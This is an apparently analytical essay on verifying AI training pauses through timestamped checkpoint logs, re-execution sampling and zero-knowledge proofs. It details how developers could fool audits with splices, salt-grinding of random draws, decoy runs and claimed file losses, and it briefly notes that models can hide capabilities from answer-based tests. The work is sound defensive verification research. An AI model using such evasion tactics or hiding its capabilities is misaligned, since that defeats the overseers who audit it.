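With the gradient check, no attempt succeeded for any of these models or segment lengths. For comparison, Su and colleagues built a simplified version of the memorization test, without the re-execution that Choi and colleagues use alongside it. This version stopped none of the attacks that had worked on Qwen3-4B without any check. Ordinary performance tests would not have detected the attacks either. In a separate experiment, the attacker changed all ten of its chosen answers in both Qwen3-4B and ResNet-152, while each model's accuracy changed by less than 0.1 percentage points.

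These attacks are subtle. A summer of hidden training should change the weights much more, enough that even a loose tolerance would catch it. The gradient check matters more for the claim that the fixes contained only safety training.

Su and colleagues estimate an overhead of 14.3% relative to unverified training for a modelled run of a million steps, in which five auditors each re-execute 5% of the 2,000-step segments. The run fine-tunes only 24.9 million of the roughly 4 billion parameters in Qwen3-4B, so the overhead could be very different for a frontier pretraining run. The estimate also excludes the one-time work of measuring normal differences. Limits measured for one set-up may not suit another. When Su and colleagues switched to a different dataset, the check wrongly rejected up to 1.1% of honest segments.

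The system relies on most auditors being honest and on the trainer putting down a deposit that it loses if it fails. A deposit may deter a hired company from saving on computing costs, but it would have to be enormous to deter a developer that expects to gain billions from breaking a pause. Su and colleagues also exclude attacks aimed directly at the optimizer state.

### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

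Re-execution requires the developer to give someone its weights, data and code. Choi and colleagues suggest running the checks on a computer cluster that both sides trust, with no outside connection. A zero-knowledge proof could make sharing the weights, data and code unnecessary. It proves cryptographically that a calculation on committed data was correct and reveals nothing else about the data. The developer could prove that 600 training steps on the committed safety data lead from the May checkpoint to the September one, without showing the verifier either model.

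*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) separates proofs that cover every update from proofs about a finished checkpoint. Only the first kind can test the developer's account of its fixes, and it takes a lot of computation. Current systems mostly prove LoRA, a less compute-intensive form of fine-tuning that leaves the main model unchanged and trains a small set of added weights called an adapter. *VeriLoRA* (2025) describes one such system. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues report that it has handled a model of 13 billion parameters at about 250 seconds per step. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) gives average proving times of 16.8 seconds per step for a small adapter and 31.2 seconds for one twice the size, with 2,048 tokens in each step. At 16.8 seconds per step, proving 10,000 steps would take almost two days. The final proof for a whole run is 4.1 MB, and a laptop can check it in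 about 0.2 seconds.

Proofs of the second kind require much less computation because the amount does not grow with the number of training steps. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) covers models of 125 million to 13 billion parameters and bases its proof on a single pass through the finished model. Its proving times are sums of measurements of individual operations on 512-token sequences. Such a proof can show that a committed model performs as well as the developer claims, but it cannot distinguish two months of hidden training from a few hours of fixes.

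Existing systems also prove a slightly different calculation from the one the chips performed. The cryptography works with whole numbers, so developers have to convert the model's floating-point numbers first. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues consider this acceptable for proving a model's output but not for proving how the model was trained, because in that case the verifier wants to know what the chips did. They also cite an estimate that proving a full training run would cost about 500,000 times as much as the training.

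Their own design would avoid most of that work by proving only a random sample of operations. During training, the developer would hash the intermediate results in every layer at every step and publish the hashes, while devices on the network recorded the traffic between machines. An auditor would then pick a step, and the developer would re-run it privately. Using the same floating-point arithmetic as the chips, the developer would prove that the sampled operations were correct and matched the published hashes.

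Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that this would add 2% to 10% to the cost of training, or $2 million to $10 million for a $100 million run. The estimate covers fixed-order calculation, hashing and storage, but not producing the proofs. Nobody has built the system, and the researchers expect a working prototype to take about three years. They list 13 open problems. The first version would cover only pretraining of dense models, which use all their weights for every token. It would not cover reinforcement learning, so a developer in OpenAI's position in August 2026 could not have used it to prove what happened in its paused run.

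## How often checkpoints must be committed

Re-running a segment takes as much compute as training it did, so long segments take a lot of compute to audit. The developer sets the segment length by choosing how often to publish an entry. In the June case, it published weekly, and its last entry before the 1 June pause was on 26 May, so the log doesn't cover the six days in between.

The amount of compute used in those six days depends on the size of the run. A run of 10^26 FLOP (floating-point operations, the usual measure of training compute) spread evenly over 90 days would use 6.7 × 10^24 FLOP in six days. Shavit puts the training of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, at 3.14 × 10^23 FLOP, so that would be enough compute for 21 runs of that size.

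More frequent entries date checkpoints more precisely, limit how much training can happen between entries, and reduce the compute needed to re-run each segment. They also increase the number of checkpoints the developer has to store and make a single false segment harder to find.

### How precise the dates are

A model that reaches some state just after one entry has to wait for the next. That entry then has to get into the log and receive a date from outside. In the worst case, the date is late by the whole interval plus the whole delay:

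dating error ≤ interval between entries + publication delay

Hashing and logging take only seconds, unless the log has a merge delay, so getting a date from outside the log is likely to be the slowest step. If the log's operator requests a timestamp token once a day, an hourly entry may wait 24 hours for its token, and the dating error can reach 25 hours. Hourly entries help only if the operator also requests a token for the tree head every hour, which costs very little. Bitcoin can't provide hourly precision because its block times are only accurate to two or three hours.

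Precision matters most when a pause begins. Suppose the developer publishes an entry every day at 18:00 and the pause starts at midnight. If the developer stops on time, it saves its final checkpoint at midnight and publishes it at 18:00 the next day. But it could keep training until just before 18:00 and publish the later checkpoint as if it were the midnight one. The extra 18 hours would add 8.3 × 10^23 FLOP, more than two and a half times the compute used to train GPT-3. If the developer later opened the record, the verifier would find a full day's worth of training steps instead of six hours' worth, but the developer could claim that it had added machines that evening. An extra entry at midnight would prevent this dispute.

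### The chance of catching a fabricated segment

Suppose a run has N segments, the developer fabricated a share s of them, and the verifier re-runs k segments chosen at random without repeats. Assume for now that re-running a fabricated segment always exposes it. The first draw misses with probability 1 − s. After a miss, one honest segment has left the pool, so the next draw is slightly less likely to miss. Multiplying the chances for all k draws gives

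P(all k miss) = (N − sN)/N × (N − sN − 1)/(N − 1) × … × (N − sN − k + 1)/(N − k + 1) ≤ (1 − s)^k

P(at least one hit) ≥ 1 − (1 − s)^k

*Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026), a design for auditing companies that fine-tune models for customers, uses the same calculation. In its example, a dishonest company has tampered with 100 of 1,000 blocks of training. A customer who checks ten blocks has about a 65% chance of catching the tampering.

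To have a 95% chance of catching a developer that fabricated 10% of its run, the verifier needs to check k randomly chosen segments, where 0.9^k ≤ 0.05. Since ln 0.05 / ln 0.9 ≈ 28.4, it needs to check 29. This slightly overestimates the number needed when a run has few segments. If nine of 90 segments are false, 25 checks are enough.

The number of segments, N, does not appear in the bound. The verifier needs about 29 draws whether the run has 90 segments or 13,000, and each draw costs less if the segments are shorter. For the 90-day run of 10^26 FLOP, the figures are:

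| Entries | Segments | Training per segment | Cost of re-running 29 segments | Chance that 29 draws include one particular segment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daily | 90 | 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP | 32% of the run | 32% |
| Hourly | 2,160 | 4.6 × 10^22 FLOP | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| Every ten minutes | 12,960 | 7.7 × 10^21 FLOP | 0.2% | 0.2% |

Shavit argues that developers would accept an overhead of 1% of their training compute much more easily than one of 20%. By that standard, daily entries are too sparse and hourly ones are about right. But 1.3% of this run is still 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP, over four times the compute used to train GPT-3. A verifier with 1,000 Nvidia H100 chips would need more than two weeks to do that much computation, assuming Shavit's figure of 10^15 operations per second per chip.

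Frequent entries do not help when the developer altered only one segment, as the last column shows. The verifier finds that segment with probability k/N, the share of the run that it re-runs. Cutting the run into more segments while still drawing 29 lowers this probability.

Comparing the logs by training time is fairer to the hourly log. If the developer faked one full day out of the 90, the daily log has one false segment and the hourly log has 24. A verifier that re-runs 32% of the training has a 32% chance of catching the false daily segment and a more than 99.9% chance of catching at least one of the false hourly segments. If it re-runs only 29 randomly chosen hourly segments, it still has about a 28% chance of catching a false one, using a twenty-fourth of the compute.

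### One false segment

A developer that understood these odds would cheat in as few segments as possible, which *Trusting What You Cannot See* identifies as the attacker's best strategy under random sampling. The most useful way to falsify a single segment is probably a splice, in which the developer trains a second model on undeclared data and switches the logged run to it between two entries. Every other segment would be genuine, so a random sample of 29 hourly segments would include the splice only 1.3% of the time.

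A splice leaves traces that a verifier can find without re-running any training. Choi and colleagues joined two GPT-2 runs after the ninth checkpoint, and the distance between neighbouring checkpoints jumped at the join. The second model also showed no memorization of the data from the segments before the join. A cheat can hide the jump by inventing several checkpoints between the two models, so that each step looks small. When Choi and colleagues tried this, the invented checkpoints failed the memorization test.

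The verifier should therefore re-run any segment in which the weights moved unusually far, in addition to the segments it draws at random. This check still misses a small change confined to one segment, such as a planted backdoor. To have a 95% chance of finding that segment, the verifier has to re-run 95% of the training.

### Drawing after the commitment

The formula holds only if the developer cannot predict the draw. Su and colleagues derive it from this seed:

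seed = H("audit", hash root of the final model, hash root of all logged checkpoints, later public random value)

Without the last ingredient, which appears only after the developer's final entry, the developer could compute the draw before publishing. If it had fabricated 10% of the run, about 1 in 21 draws of 29 segments would miss every false segment. The developer would only have to keep changing a salt and recomputing the seed until it got one of those draws, which would take about 21 tries on average.

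Waiting until the end of the run to hold the draw is safest, but the developer must then keep every checkpoint until the draw, since any of them might be drawn.

### What happened in SciCheck's tests

Nguyen and colleagues designed SciCheck to avoid storing every checkpoint. Once an epoch's Merkle root is on the ledger, a new random value selects some of that epoch's segments, and the scientist who trained the model keeps those and deletes the rest. The disk never holds more than one epoch of checkpoints plus the segments selected so far.

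The tests of the draws used three small networks: one that classifies particle-physics data, one that tells cats from dogs, and one that compresses and reconstructs images of handwritten digits. The networks had between about 100,000 and 500,000 parameters. The main experiment covered 1,620 training runs, and the verifier drew ten segments of 50 steps from each. In the fabricated runs, the cheat stopped training early and logged the last real checkpoint again for every skipped step.

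| Share of the run fabricated | Share passing, according to the bound | Share passing, measured |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | at most 35% | 31% to 49% |
| 30% | at most 3% | 2% to 4% |
| 50% | at most 0.1% | 0% |

Each measured range covers the three networks, with 45 runs per network. The 49% comes from the cat-and-dog network, where 22 of 45 cheats passed. Nguyen and colleagues traced each case and found that in 21 of them, none of the ten draws had landed on a fabricated segment. The exact chance of that was 30% per run, so about 14 such cases would be expected in 45 runs. A surplus this large should occur by luck only about once in a hundred tries, though one such result is less surprising among nine combinations of network and share.

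In the 22nd case, the verifier did draw a partly false segment, the one in which the cheat had stopped training after 35 of the 50 steps. The segment passed because its error was 0.58 and the tolerance for that network was 0.65. The bound assumes that a false segment always fails, but a loose tolerance can let one pass.

SciCheck also tries to screen runs without any checkpoints, using gradient statistics that the scientist reports for each step. This did not work against fabrication. Cheats filled the missing part of the record with noisy copies of their own earlier statistics, and the detectors ranked a fabricated run as more suspicious than an honest one at most 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Nearly all the useful detection came from re-executing segments, which exposed every run in which the cheat had flipped the signs of gradients or corrupted the training data, since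 both affected every step.

Deleting the checkpoints not drawn for the spot-check after each epoch cut peak storage by a factor of 5 to 17. Keeping every checkpoint of the largest particle-physics network would have taken 3.8 GB. The spot-check itself took less than 1.5 seconds per run. However, the whole procedure took 1.5 to 2.3 times as much computation as retraining the model, mainly because the verifier trains its own reference model to set the tolerance, which no verifier could do for a frontier model.

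A trillion-parameter model is two million times larger than the largest network in these tests. Nguyen and colleagues also did not build the ledger. Their software picked the segments when each run started instead of using a random value published after a commitment. The experiments are good evidence for the arithmetic of random draws, but they did not test the logging.

### When the draws run out

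Nguyen and colleagues themselves point out a flaw in drawing a fixed number of segments and revealing them epoch by epoch. A scientist who has seen all ten draws knows the verifier will check nothing else, and can fabricate the rest of the run without risk.

The same flaw would be serious at frontier scale. If a verifier makes 29 random draws from 2,160 hourly segments, the last segment drawn falls on average about 71 hours before the end of the run. The developer would then have about three days to train on whatever it liked, enough for 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, or about ten times the compute used to train GPT-3.

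Nguyen and colleagues suggest deciding independently whether to re-run each segment, so that the developer learns nothing about future draws from past ones. With 2,160 segments and a target of 29 re-runs, each segment has a 29/2,160, or 1.34%, chance of selection. The number of re-runs then varies, typically between about 24 and 34, and the chance of catching a 10% fabrication drops slightly, to 94.6%. Raising the selection probability to 1.4% per segment, or 30 draws on average, brings the chance of detection back above 95%.

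Even when draws are independent, a developer can benefit from watching the audits. A developer that fabricates a segment on Monday may learn on Tuesday whether it was caught, and can then decide whether to continue. *Trusting What You Cannot See* recommends auditing only after all commitments are in, where feasible, because a cheater that can watch the audits may adjust how much it tampers. A developer might also claim that a disk failure destroyed the checkpoint the verifier drew. The rules have to treat a missing checkpoint as a failed check, because otherwise a developer could use this excuse to avoid being caught.

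### Storing the checkpoints

Large training runs already save their state often because they often crash. *TierCheck* (Han, Jiang et al., 2026) cites a 54-day stretch of training for Meta's Llama 3 with 466 interruptions, or one every 2.8 hours. Unexpected failures of chips and machines caused 419 of them. Each failure erases the work done since the last save. A developer that publishes hourly entries would therefore not have to save much more often than it already has reason to, but it would have to keep what it saved.

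At 14 TB per checkpoint, keeping one a day for 90 days takes 1.3 PB (petabytes, or thousands of terabytes), one an hour takes 30 PB, and one every ten minutes takes 181 PB. Han and colleagues give the same 14 bytes per parameter for a full snapshot. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) reports a measured checkpoint of 1,863 GiB for a model with 166.7 billion parameters, which is 12 bytes per parameter. The software saves only the 32-bit numbers and rebuilds the 16-bit working copy of the weights after loading. At 12 bytes per parameter, keeping hourly checkpoints of a trillion-parameter model for 90 days would take 26 PB.

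At an assumed price of $20 per terabyte per month, storing 30 PB costs about $600,000 a month. That is tolerable during a $100 million run but harder to justify for the five years or more that might pass before a dispute.

*BitSnap* (2025) reports compressing model states 16-fold and optimizer states 2-fold, which would bring 14 TB down to about 6 TB. But its method includes quantization, which rounds the numbers, so the restored checkpoint would not match the hash of the original. The developer would have to log the hash of the compressed version, and a re-run would start from slightly wrong values.

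Dropping the optimizer state would save 12 of the 14 TB. The remaining weights would still identify the model and show how much it had changed, but *DataStates-LLM* (2026) stresses that training cannot restart without the optimizer state.

Another option, included in *Trusting What You Cannot See*, is to log every hour but keep only some of the checkpoints and rebuild the others when a verifier asks for them. To rebuild the 15:00 checkpoint from the one saved at midnight, the developer repeats 15 hours of training. The result matches the logged hash only if the training repeats bit for bit. If it does, keeping one checkpoint a day would mean repeating an average of 11.5 hours of training per draw, or 15% of the run for 29 draws. Keeping one every six hours would take 5 PB of storage and reduce the repeated training to about 3% of the run.

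Su and colleagues recommend the longest interval that keeps false alarms and undetected manipulation within set limits, which seems to conflict with the case for hourly entries. They favor long intervals because their auditors re-run a fixed share of the training, for instance 5%, so shorter segments don't reduce the training they repeat and only add more loading and checking of files. Total compute was 16.5 times that of unverified training with one step per segment, 1.29 times with 100 steps, and 1.14 times with 2,000 steps. Going from one step per segment to 2,000 also reduced storage from 90.6 TiB to 46.5 GiB. A verifier that instead draws a fixed number of segments uses less compute as segments get shorter, until loading takes longer than training. Ten-minute segments approach that point, because the verifier has to move two checkpoints, or 28 TB, for each one, which takes nearly five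 minutes at 100 GB per second.

### What to delete, and when

Han and colleagues' system removes a temporary copy only after the matching full checkpoint is safe in remote storage. A checkpoint log needs a similar rule: the developer may delete an hourly checkpoint only after its entry has an outside date and the draw covering it has taken place.

With a draw every day, the developer would hold:

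- the current day's hourly checkpoints, about 0.35 PB
- both ends of each drawn segment, about 0.84 PB by the end of a run with 30 draws
- one checkpoint per day for later questions, 1.26 PB over 90 days

This comes to about 2.5 PB, a twelfth of the storage needed to keep everything. The daily checkpoints let a verifier look for splices long after the run, and re-run a whole suspicious day if it has the compute. The verifier would need less compute if the developer repeated a long segment and saved it in smaller pieces, as Choi and colleagues suggest. However, the developer has to commit to the new pieces before the verifier chooses among them. If the verifier re-ran only one hour-long piece, it would miss a single false hour in that day 23 times out of 24.

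### Fixed, random and event-triggered entries

| Schedule | What it does well | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed times | Anyone can notice a missing entry | The developer knows when the next save is due and can prepare for it |
| Random times | The developer cannot prepare for a particular moment | Outsiders need a public rule to tell whether an entry is missing |
| Events, such as the start of a pause | Dates the moments that people argue about | The developer decides what counts as an event, and silence between events means little |

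Shavit proposes that chips take snapshots at random moments, because a developer that knew the schedule could swap in fake weights just before each one. This is less of a concern for a log of linked checkpoints. A chip snapshot captures only one moment, whereas every step of the declared run falls in some segment between checkpoints, and the verifier can check any segment. Choosing segments at random therefore provides most of the protection that random timing would.

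A rule could still require checkpoints to be logged at random times, for example by making the developer log one within ten minutes whenever a public beacon's latest number met some condition. This would make the run harder to manage, for a fairly small gain.

Events need definitions that leave the developer little discretion, which is hardest to achieve for restarts. After a crash, the run usually resumes from its latest saved state, but a developer may go back several days if training has become unstable. The abandoned segments should stay in the log and in the draw. Otherwise, a developer could hide any training by labeling it a failed attempt.

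### A schedule for a run in progress

No published standard sets a frequency for checkpoint logs. The following schedule is an inference from the figures above, and nobody has tested it on a real run.

For a run of about 10^26 FLOP, the developer would publish an entry every hour and get a timestamp token for each hour's tree head. It would also add an entry whenever it started or ended the run, went back to an earlier checkpoint, changed the data or settings, or gave a copy of the model to a tester. Every night, a public random value would select each of that day's segments with 1.4% probability. The developer would keep the checkpoints listed earlier and could delete the others. After the run, the verifier would re-run the selected segments and a few others that it chose where the daily checkpoints lay unusually far apart.

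The interval between commitments should be set by the amount of training computation rather than by elapsed time. A 90-day run of 10^27 FLOP would use about 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP every hour, more than the entire training of GPT-3. An agreement could set a limit, such as 5 × 10^22 FLOP between entries, so that developers with larger clusters would commit checkpoints more often. Under that limit, a small experiment of 10^22 FLOP would need to commit only its first and last checkpoints.

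Competitors also learn more from hourly entries than from weekly ones. Unless the developer hides the run's public fields, they would see a stalled run within an hour or two.

### A schedule for a pause

During a pause, the developer could go on publishing the same hash every day, which would produce 92 identical entries from 1 June to 31 August. It could do this without still having the file, because republishing a hash only requires copying 64 characters. Hashing the whole checkpoint together with each day's public random value would show that the file still existed, and a verifier with its own copy could confirm the result. Neither method involves the training chips, so an outsider could not tell from the entries whether the developer had stopped training or had trained a copy of the model all summer.

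Daily entries still have modest uses. If the developer signs a daily statement that it has not trained the model, and someone later proves otherwise, the developer cannot call the breach a misunderstanding about dates. The entries also show that the developer still has access to its key and that the log still accepts its submissions.

The entries that matter most are those at either end of the pause. Extending the same reasoning, and again without any trial to support it, the developer would do the following:

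1. At the start, log the latest checkpoint of every run above an agreed size within an hour, and keep those checkpoints in full until the dispute period ends.
2. During the pause, log any permitted training, such as safety fixes, as often as an ordinary run.
3. Before restarting, log the checkpoint from which training will continue, and use a public random value from that day to set the order of the data.
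4. After restarting, let the verifier re-run all of the first 24 hourly segments.

The last step takes 1.1% of the compute of a 10^26 FLOP run. It is worthwhile because a developer with a secretly trained model has to get it into the log somehow, and the restart is the natural place to switch. A more patient developer would wait a few weeks before switching. The verifier would then depend on the daily checkpoints, which should still show a jump in the weights if the secret model had moved far from the logged one.

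## Decoy checkpoints and selective disclosure

If a developer first computes a model's weights in August, it cannot have logged their hash in May. At most, it could have logged a random value in May as a placeholder. It could not then find a checkpoint that hashes to that value, so it would have nothing to show when a verifier asks for the data.

But a dishonest developer still chooses which checkpoints to log and, unless the rules prevent it, which entries to open. It can exploit that freedom with decoy checkpoints, which are genuine but misleading.

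### Opening only the favourable run

Suppose the pause allows small runs, and the developer logs 20 runs over the summer. In September it opens one, and the verifier confirms that it consists of a few hours of safety fixes. All 20 runs are correctly signed and dated, and everything the developer has said about the opened one is true. But another of the 20 is two months of heavy training, and the developer will never choose to open it.

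The remedy is for the verifier to choose. If it draws five of the 20 runs at random, the heavy run stays closed with probability 15/20, or 75%. More generally, if k of N runs break the rules and the verifier opens m, the chance of missing all k is

P(all k stay closed) = C(N − k, m) / C(N, m),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. For 20 runs, this gives:

| Runs that break the rules | 5 opened | 10 opened | 15 opened |
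|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 50% | 25% |
| 2 | 55% | 24% | 5% |
| 3 | 40% | 11% | 0.9% |
| 5 | 19% | 1.6% | 0.006% |

A small random sample is therefore unlikely to include the run in which a developer hides everything. The verifier has to open 19 of the 20 runs to have a 95% chance of opening that one.

A 25% risk of being caught may still deter cheating if the penalty is large enough. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff, 2026) describes a protocol for audits of this kind and includes a simple model of deterrence. A developer that cheats has probability p of being caught. It loses R if it is caught and gains G if it isn't, so cheating has no positive expected gain when p ≥ G/(G + R). At p = 25%, the loss has to be at least three times the gain, so a developer that expected to make $5 billion from breaking the pause would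 have to risk losing at least $15 billion.

The verifier can improve its odds by drawing entries at random instead of runs, because longer runs should have more entries. Suppose the heavy run has 1,400 hourly entries and the other 19 runs have ten each. The chance that five randomly drawn entries all miss the heavy run is about 1 in 43,000. A cheat could avoid this by logging the heavy run as sparsely as a small one, so the verifier should also draw some runs at random. If it opens a run with too few entries, it will find far more computation between consecutive entries than the rules allow.

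AI developers have already used selective disclosure to their advantage on Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks models by having users vote between two anonymous answers. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that the site let a few companies test many versions privately and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 in one month before it released Llama 4. Singh and colleagues, several of whom work at Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard, used simulations and a live experiment to show that picking the best of several versions inflates a model's rating. They recommend that the site permanently publish every score and limit each company to, for example, three private versions at a time. An append-only log already prevents a developer from withdrawing an entry, but the developer can still leave an entry unopened, which is much like leaving a score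 unpublished.

### An old checkpoint presented as the latest

At the start of the pause, the developer has to hand over its latest checkpoint for safety testing. It hands over the one from 12 May, although training continued until the end of the month, so the testers examine a weaker model than the developer has. The checkpoint matches its log entry and the date is correct, but the claim that it is the latest is false.

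If the developer logged the run's later checkpoints, anyone can detect the lie from the numbered chain of entries, because numbers 3 and 4 follow the 12 May entry, which is number 2 in its run. If the developer stopped logging after 12 May, the chain ends there, and the log looks the same as if the run had stopped.

The developer could also log the 12 May weights again on 1 June with fresh salts, so that the entry looks new. A verifier that opened both entries would find the same hash of the weights in both. If the new entry claimed any training since 12 May, rerunning that training would show that the weights should have changed.

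The schedule for a pause already requires the developer to log each large run's latest checkpoint when the pause starts. The developer should add to this closing entry a signed statement that the run has no later checkpoint. The verifier opens the closing entry and the one before it, and re-runs the training between them. This check cannot reveal a later checkpoint that the developer kept off the log, but the signed statement replaces a vague claim about the "latest" model with a specific claim about one file.

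### A minor run presented as the main one

A developer could pause a medium-sized run and widely publicize the pause while a larger run continues. The medium-sized run would have a full set of log entries, and every segment would pass re-execution. The log would correctly show that the run took place and stopped, and the only false claim would be that it was the developer's main run. OpenAI said in August 2026 that the run it was holding was its largest planned reinforcement learning run. Log entries could have shown that this run existed, but not that OpenAI had no larger one.

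An agreement should therefore avoid terms such as "main run" and "most advanced model" and cover every run above a set amount of training compute. The developer could still try to stay under the limit by splitting a run. Shavit describes a developer that reports one long run as many short ones, each starting where the last one ended. He proposes requiring every run to start from random weights that the verifier can regenerate from a short seed.

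That would be too strict for a pause that allows safety fixes, because fixes have to start from an existing model. A verifier could instead add up the compute along each model's whole history. Every entry commits to the checkpoint its training started from, so a verifier that opens the records can trace a model back to its random starting weights. Twelve runs of 10^25 FLOP, each continuing from the last, would then count as one run of 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP.

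### Checkpoints logged late

Suppose an agreement limits how fast developers may advance. A developer finishes a training run in March, then logs one of its checkpoints each week until June. Each timestamp correctly shows that a checkpoint existed by that date, but someone reading the log could wrongly conclude that the developer worked steadily over those three months.

A verifier who re-runs a segment learns how much computation it took. If the developer's cluster could have done that work in an hour, it could have spent the other 167 hours of that week on something else. The developer might reply that it used only a small part of the cluster, and the verifier cannot check that from the log alone.

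A stronger rule adds a deadline to the remedy for forward-dating. The developer uses a newly published random value to order each segment's data and has to log the result within, say, a day. If re-execution confirms that the segment used that value, the training must have happened within that day.

### Registering runs before they start

In all four cases, the developer benefits from deciding afterwards which run or checkpoint to present. Registration limits that choice by having the developer log each run's label, starting point and maximum compute before its first training step. Shavit suggests that developers also commit to the settings and training data at the start, though he notes that this is hard for reinforcement learning, which produces data during training.

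Research on small prediction models shows why an audit after training is not enough. In *Adversarial Multiplicity*, Chou, Huynh and colleagues (2026) trained thousands of models to estimate how much climate change contributes to extreme wildfires in California. Their reference model estimated the contribution at 0.32. By choosing among models whose error was within 1% of the reference model's, they could get any result from −0.11 to 0.48. An auditor with the data and code could retrain the chosen model exactly and would find nothing wrong. Of the safeguards they compared, only a plan registered in advance exposed the choice.

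Chou and colleagues also examined 54 laws, guidance documents and standards, along with 11 court rulings. No field they covered required such a plan, though some researchers register one voluntarily. They recommend registering a plan for one-off analyses but doubt it would suit products that companies constantly update, because even the goals can change. A register of training runs could avoid much of this difficulty by recording that a run exists, where it starts and how large it may grow, while leaving the developer free to change its methods.

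Registration also lets the verifier simply check that every model the developer releases traces back to a registered run. Releasing one that does not is a violation, whatever the explanation. The register must specify the starting weights. Otherwise, as Choi and colleagues point out, a developer could easily produce a false record by declaring the finished model to be the starting point.

SciCheck, the system for scientists described earlier by Nguyen and colleagues, requires the scientist to post a full plan before each training run that is to be verified. The ledger keeps every plan with its verdict, including the rejected ones. But the scientist may run any number of experiments beforehand without recording them, so registration can miss a lot of training. That is reasonable in a laboratory, where the question is whether one result is sound, but during a pause the unrecorded training could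 be the violation.

A declared count partly fills this gap. Every month, the developer would sign a statement such as "We have carried out 20 runs above 10^23 FLOP, and all of them are in the log." The count should include runs by subsidiaries and contractors, who may log under other keys. Nobody can confirm the number from the log, but the discovery of a 21st run would show that the developer had signed a false statement.

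### One list, one draw

A developer can manipulate even a random draw if it can submit its list of runs more than once. Reordering the same 20 runs or changing a salt gives a new list and therefore a different draw. The developer could submit five versions and show the verifier only one whose draw missed the heavy run. It would be caught only if all five draws hit that run. If each draw has a 25% chance of hitting it, that happens about once in a thousand times. In the deterrence model above, the penalty would then have to be 1,023 times the gain.

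Karamuk and colleagues prevent this by having the verifier fix a name for the audit in advance. Several independent servers each accept only one list under that name. The verifier requires receipts from all of them, so one honest server is enough to stop a second list from succeeding. The selection depends on a public random value that appears a few seconds after submission. Afterwards, the verifier asks the servers directly which list they hold. Otherwise, a developer that disliked the selection could falsely claim its submission had failed and try again under a new name.

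Under the strict rule, an honest developer could fail an audit because of a genuine fault. In one set of tests, 14 of 140 submissions failed to reach all three servers in time, though only when the researchers deliberately delayed some messages by 2.5 seconds or more. A checkpoint log can allow hours instead of seconds between the submission and the draw. It also keeps every version of the list public, so the rule can simply be that the first version counts.

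### Entries that stay closed

The developer might refuse to open an entry the verifier has drawn. Shavit would treat a refusal as a sign of guilt, as in a financial audit. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) note in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that the same presumption exists in nuclear non-proliferation, and that an agreement could also make refusal itself a violation. Under Karamuk and colleagues' protocol, the audit fails if any selected item stays closed.

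In economic models of disclosure, if buyers know that a seller has information and could reveal it at no cost, they assume the worst when the seller stays silent, so nearly every seller has a reason to disclose. *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) considers managers who might have no information to reveal. Outsiders cannot tell whether a silent manager is hiding bad news or has nothing to report, so some bad news stays hidden.

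A developer that has logged a checkpoint can't easily claim it never existed, but can still claim to have lost the file. This claim is more suspicious if honest developers rarely lose files. Suppose one developer in ten is hiding a violation and would refuse to open the entry. If honest developers have lost the file 2% of the time, about 85% of unopened entries conceal a violation, but that share falls to about 36% if they have lost it 20% of the time.

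A strict rule could also punish honest developers for ordinary accidents. The schedule proposed earlier involves about 30 drawn segments, or 60 checkpoints. If each checkpoint has a 1% chance of being lost, an honest developer has a 45% chance of losing at least one. Keeping a second copy of each, which fails independently of the first, reduces that chance to 0.6%. At 14 TB per checkpoint, the second copies would cost about $17,000 a month at the storage price assumed earlier. A frontier developer could afford this, so an agreement could require it.

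The rules could then be strict but reasonable. A drawn entry would count as failed if the developer did not open it within 30 days. The developer would have to report a lost file in the log as soon as it noticed, and a loss reported only after the draw would also count as a failure. A loss reported before the draw could be excused, since the developer would not yet know which entries would be drawn, but a cheating developer might report its most incriminating checkpoints lost in advance. The agreement should therefore cap excused losses and require the developer to rebuild the missing checkpoint from an earlier one where possible.

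### Testing what the model can do

Capability tests can expose a decoy that passes every other check. Suppose the developer opens a checkpoint that it calls its most advanced model as of 1 June, then releases a far better one in September and attributes the difference to a few hours of safety fixes. A large gap between the two models' scores on the same tests would make that explanation hard to believe. The verifier would need to use the same tools and settings for both, because a model can do much better with more time or a search engine.

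A developer could also make the opened checkpoint look weaker or stronger than it is. Choi and colleagues warn that developers can hide a model's capabilities from tests based only on its answers. A verifier with the weights can also train a copy on a task to see how well it could do, a kind of test that Shavit includes among possible benchmarks. But if the developer trains a stronger model in secret and never releases it, the verifier can't compare the two, and the opened checkpoint may look like the best the developer has.

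### Thousands of experiments

A frontier developer may run thousands of experiments a year, most of them small and many of them failures. Logging 5,000 experiments with two entries each would take less than 2 MB. If each experiment trained a model with 10 billion parameters, storing both checkpoints from every experiment would take 1.4 PB and cost about $28,000 a month.

Secrecy and staff time are likely to be bigger problems. Competitors can learn from a failed experiment what not to try, so developers will resist opening their failures even to a trusted verifier. Researchers also start and abandon experiments within hours, and some will forget to register them. These omissions could affect other checks too. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) describes a way to recognise declared work from the electric current that chips draw, but the method failed when its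 reference list was missing a declared job.

A threshold would spare developers most of this work. Runs below 10^23 FLOP, for example, could be exempt from individual registration. But a thousand runs just under that limit would add up to almost 10^26 FLOP, so the developer should still declare the total compute of its exempt runs. It should also register any run that continues from an exempt one and brings their combined compute over the limit.

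Failed runs above the threshold, like abandoned segments, should stay in the log and in the draw. The developer would mark the run as abandoned and keep its last checkpoint until the dispute period ends. The verifier could examine the checkpoint on a computer cluster that both sides trust, then report only whether the run complied with the rules.

### Does an incomplete log do more harm than good?

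The strongest argument against checkpoint logs is that they could make a developer's false claim to have paused training more believable. Most people won't read the rules about what a log covers, so when they hear that an independent verifier checked a developer's records and found no violation, they will conclude that the developer stopped training. A dishonest developer might publish an excellent log for this reason, and governments might then see less need for inspections that could find a hidden training run.

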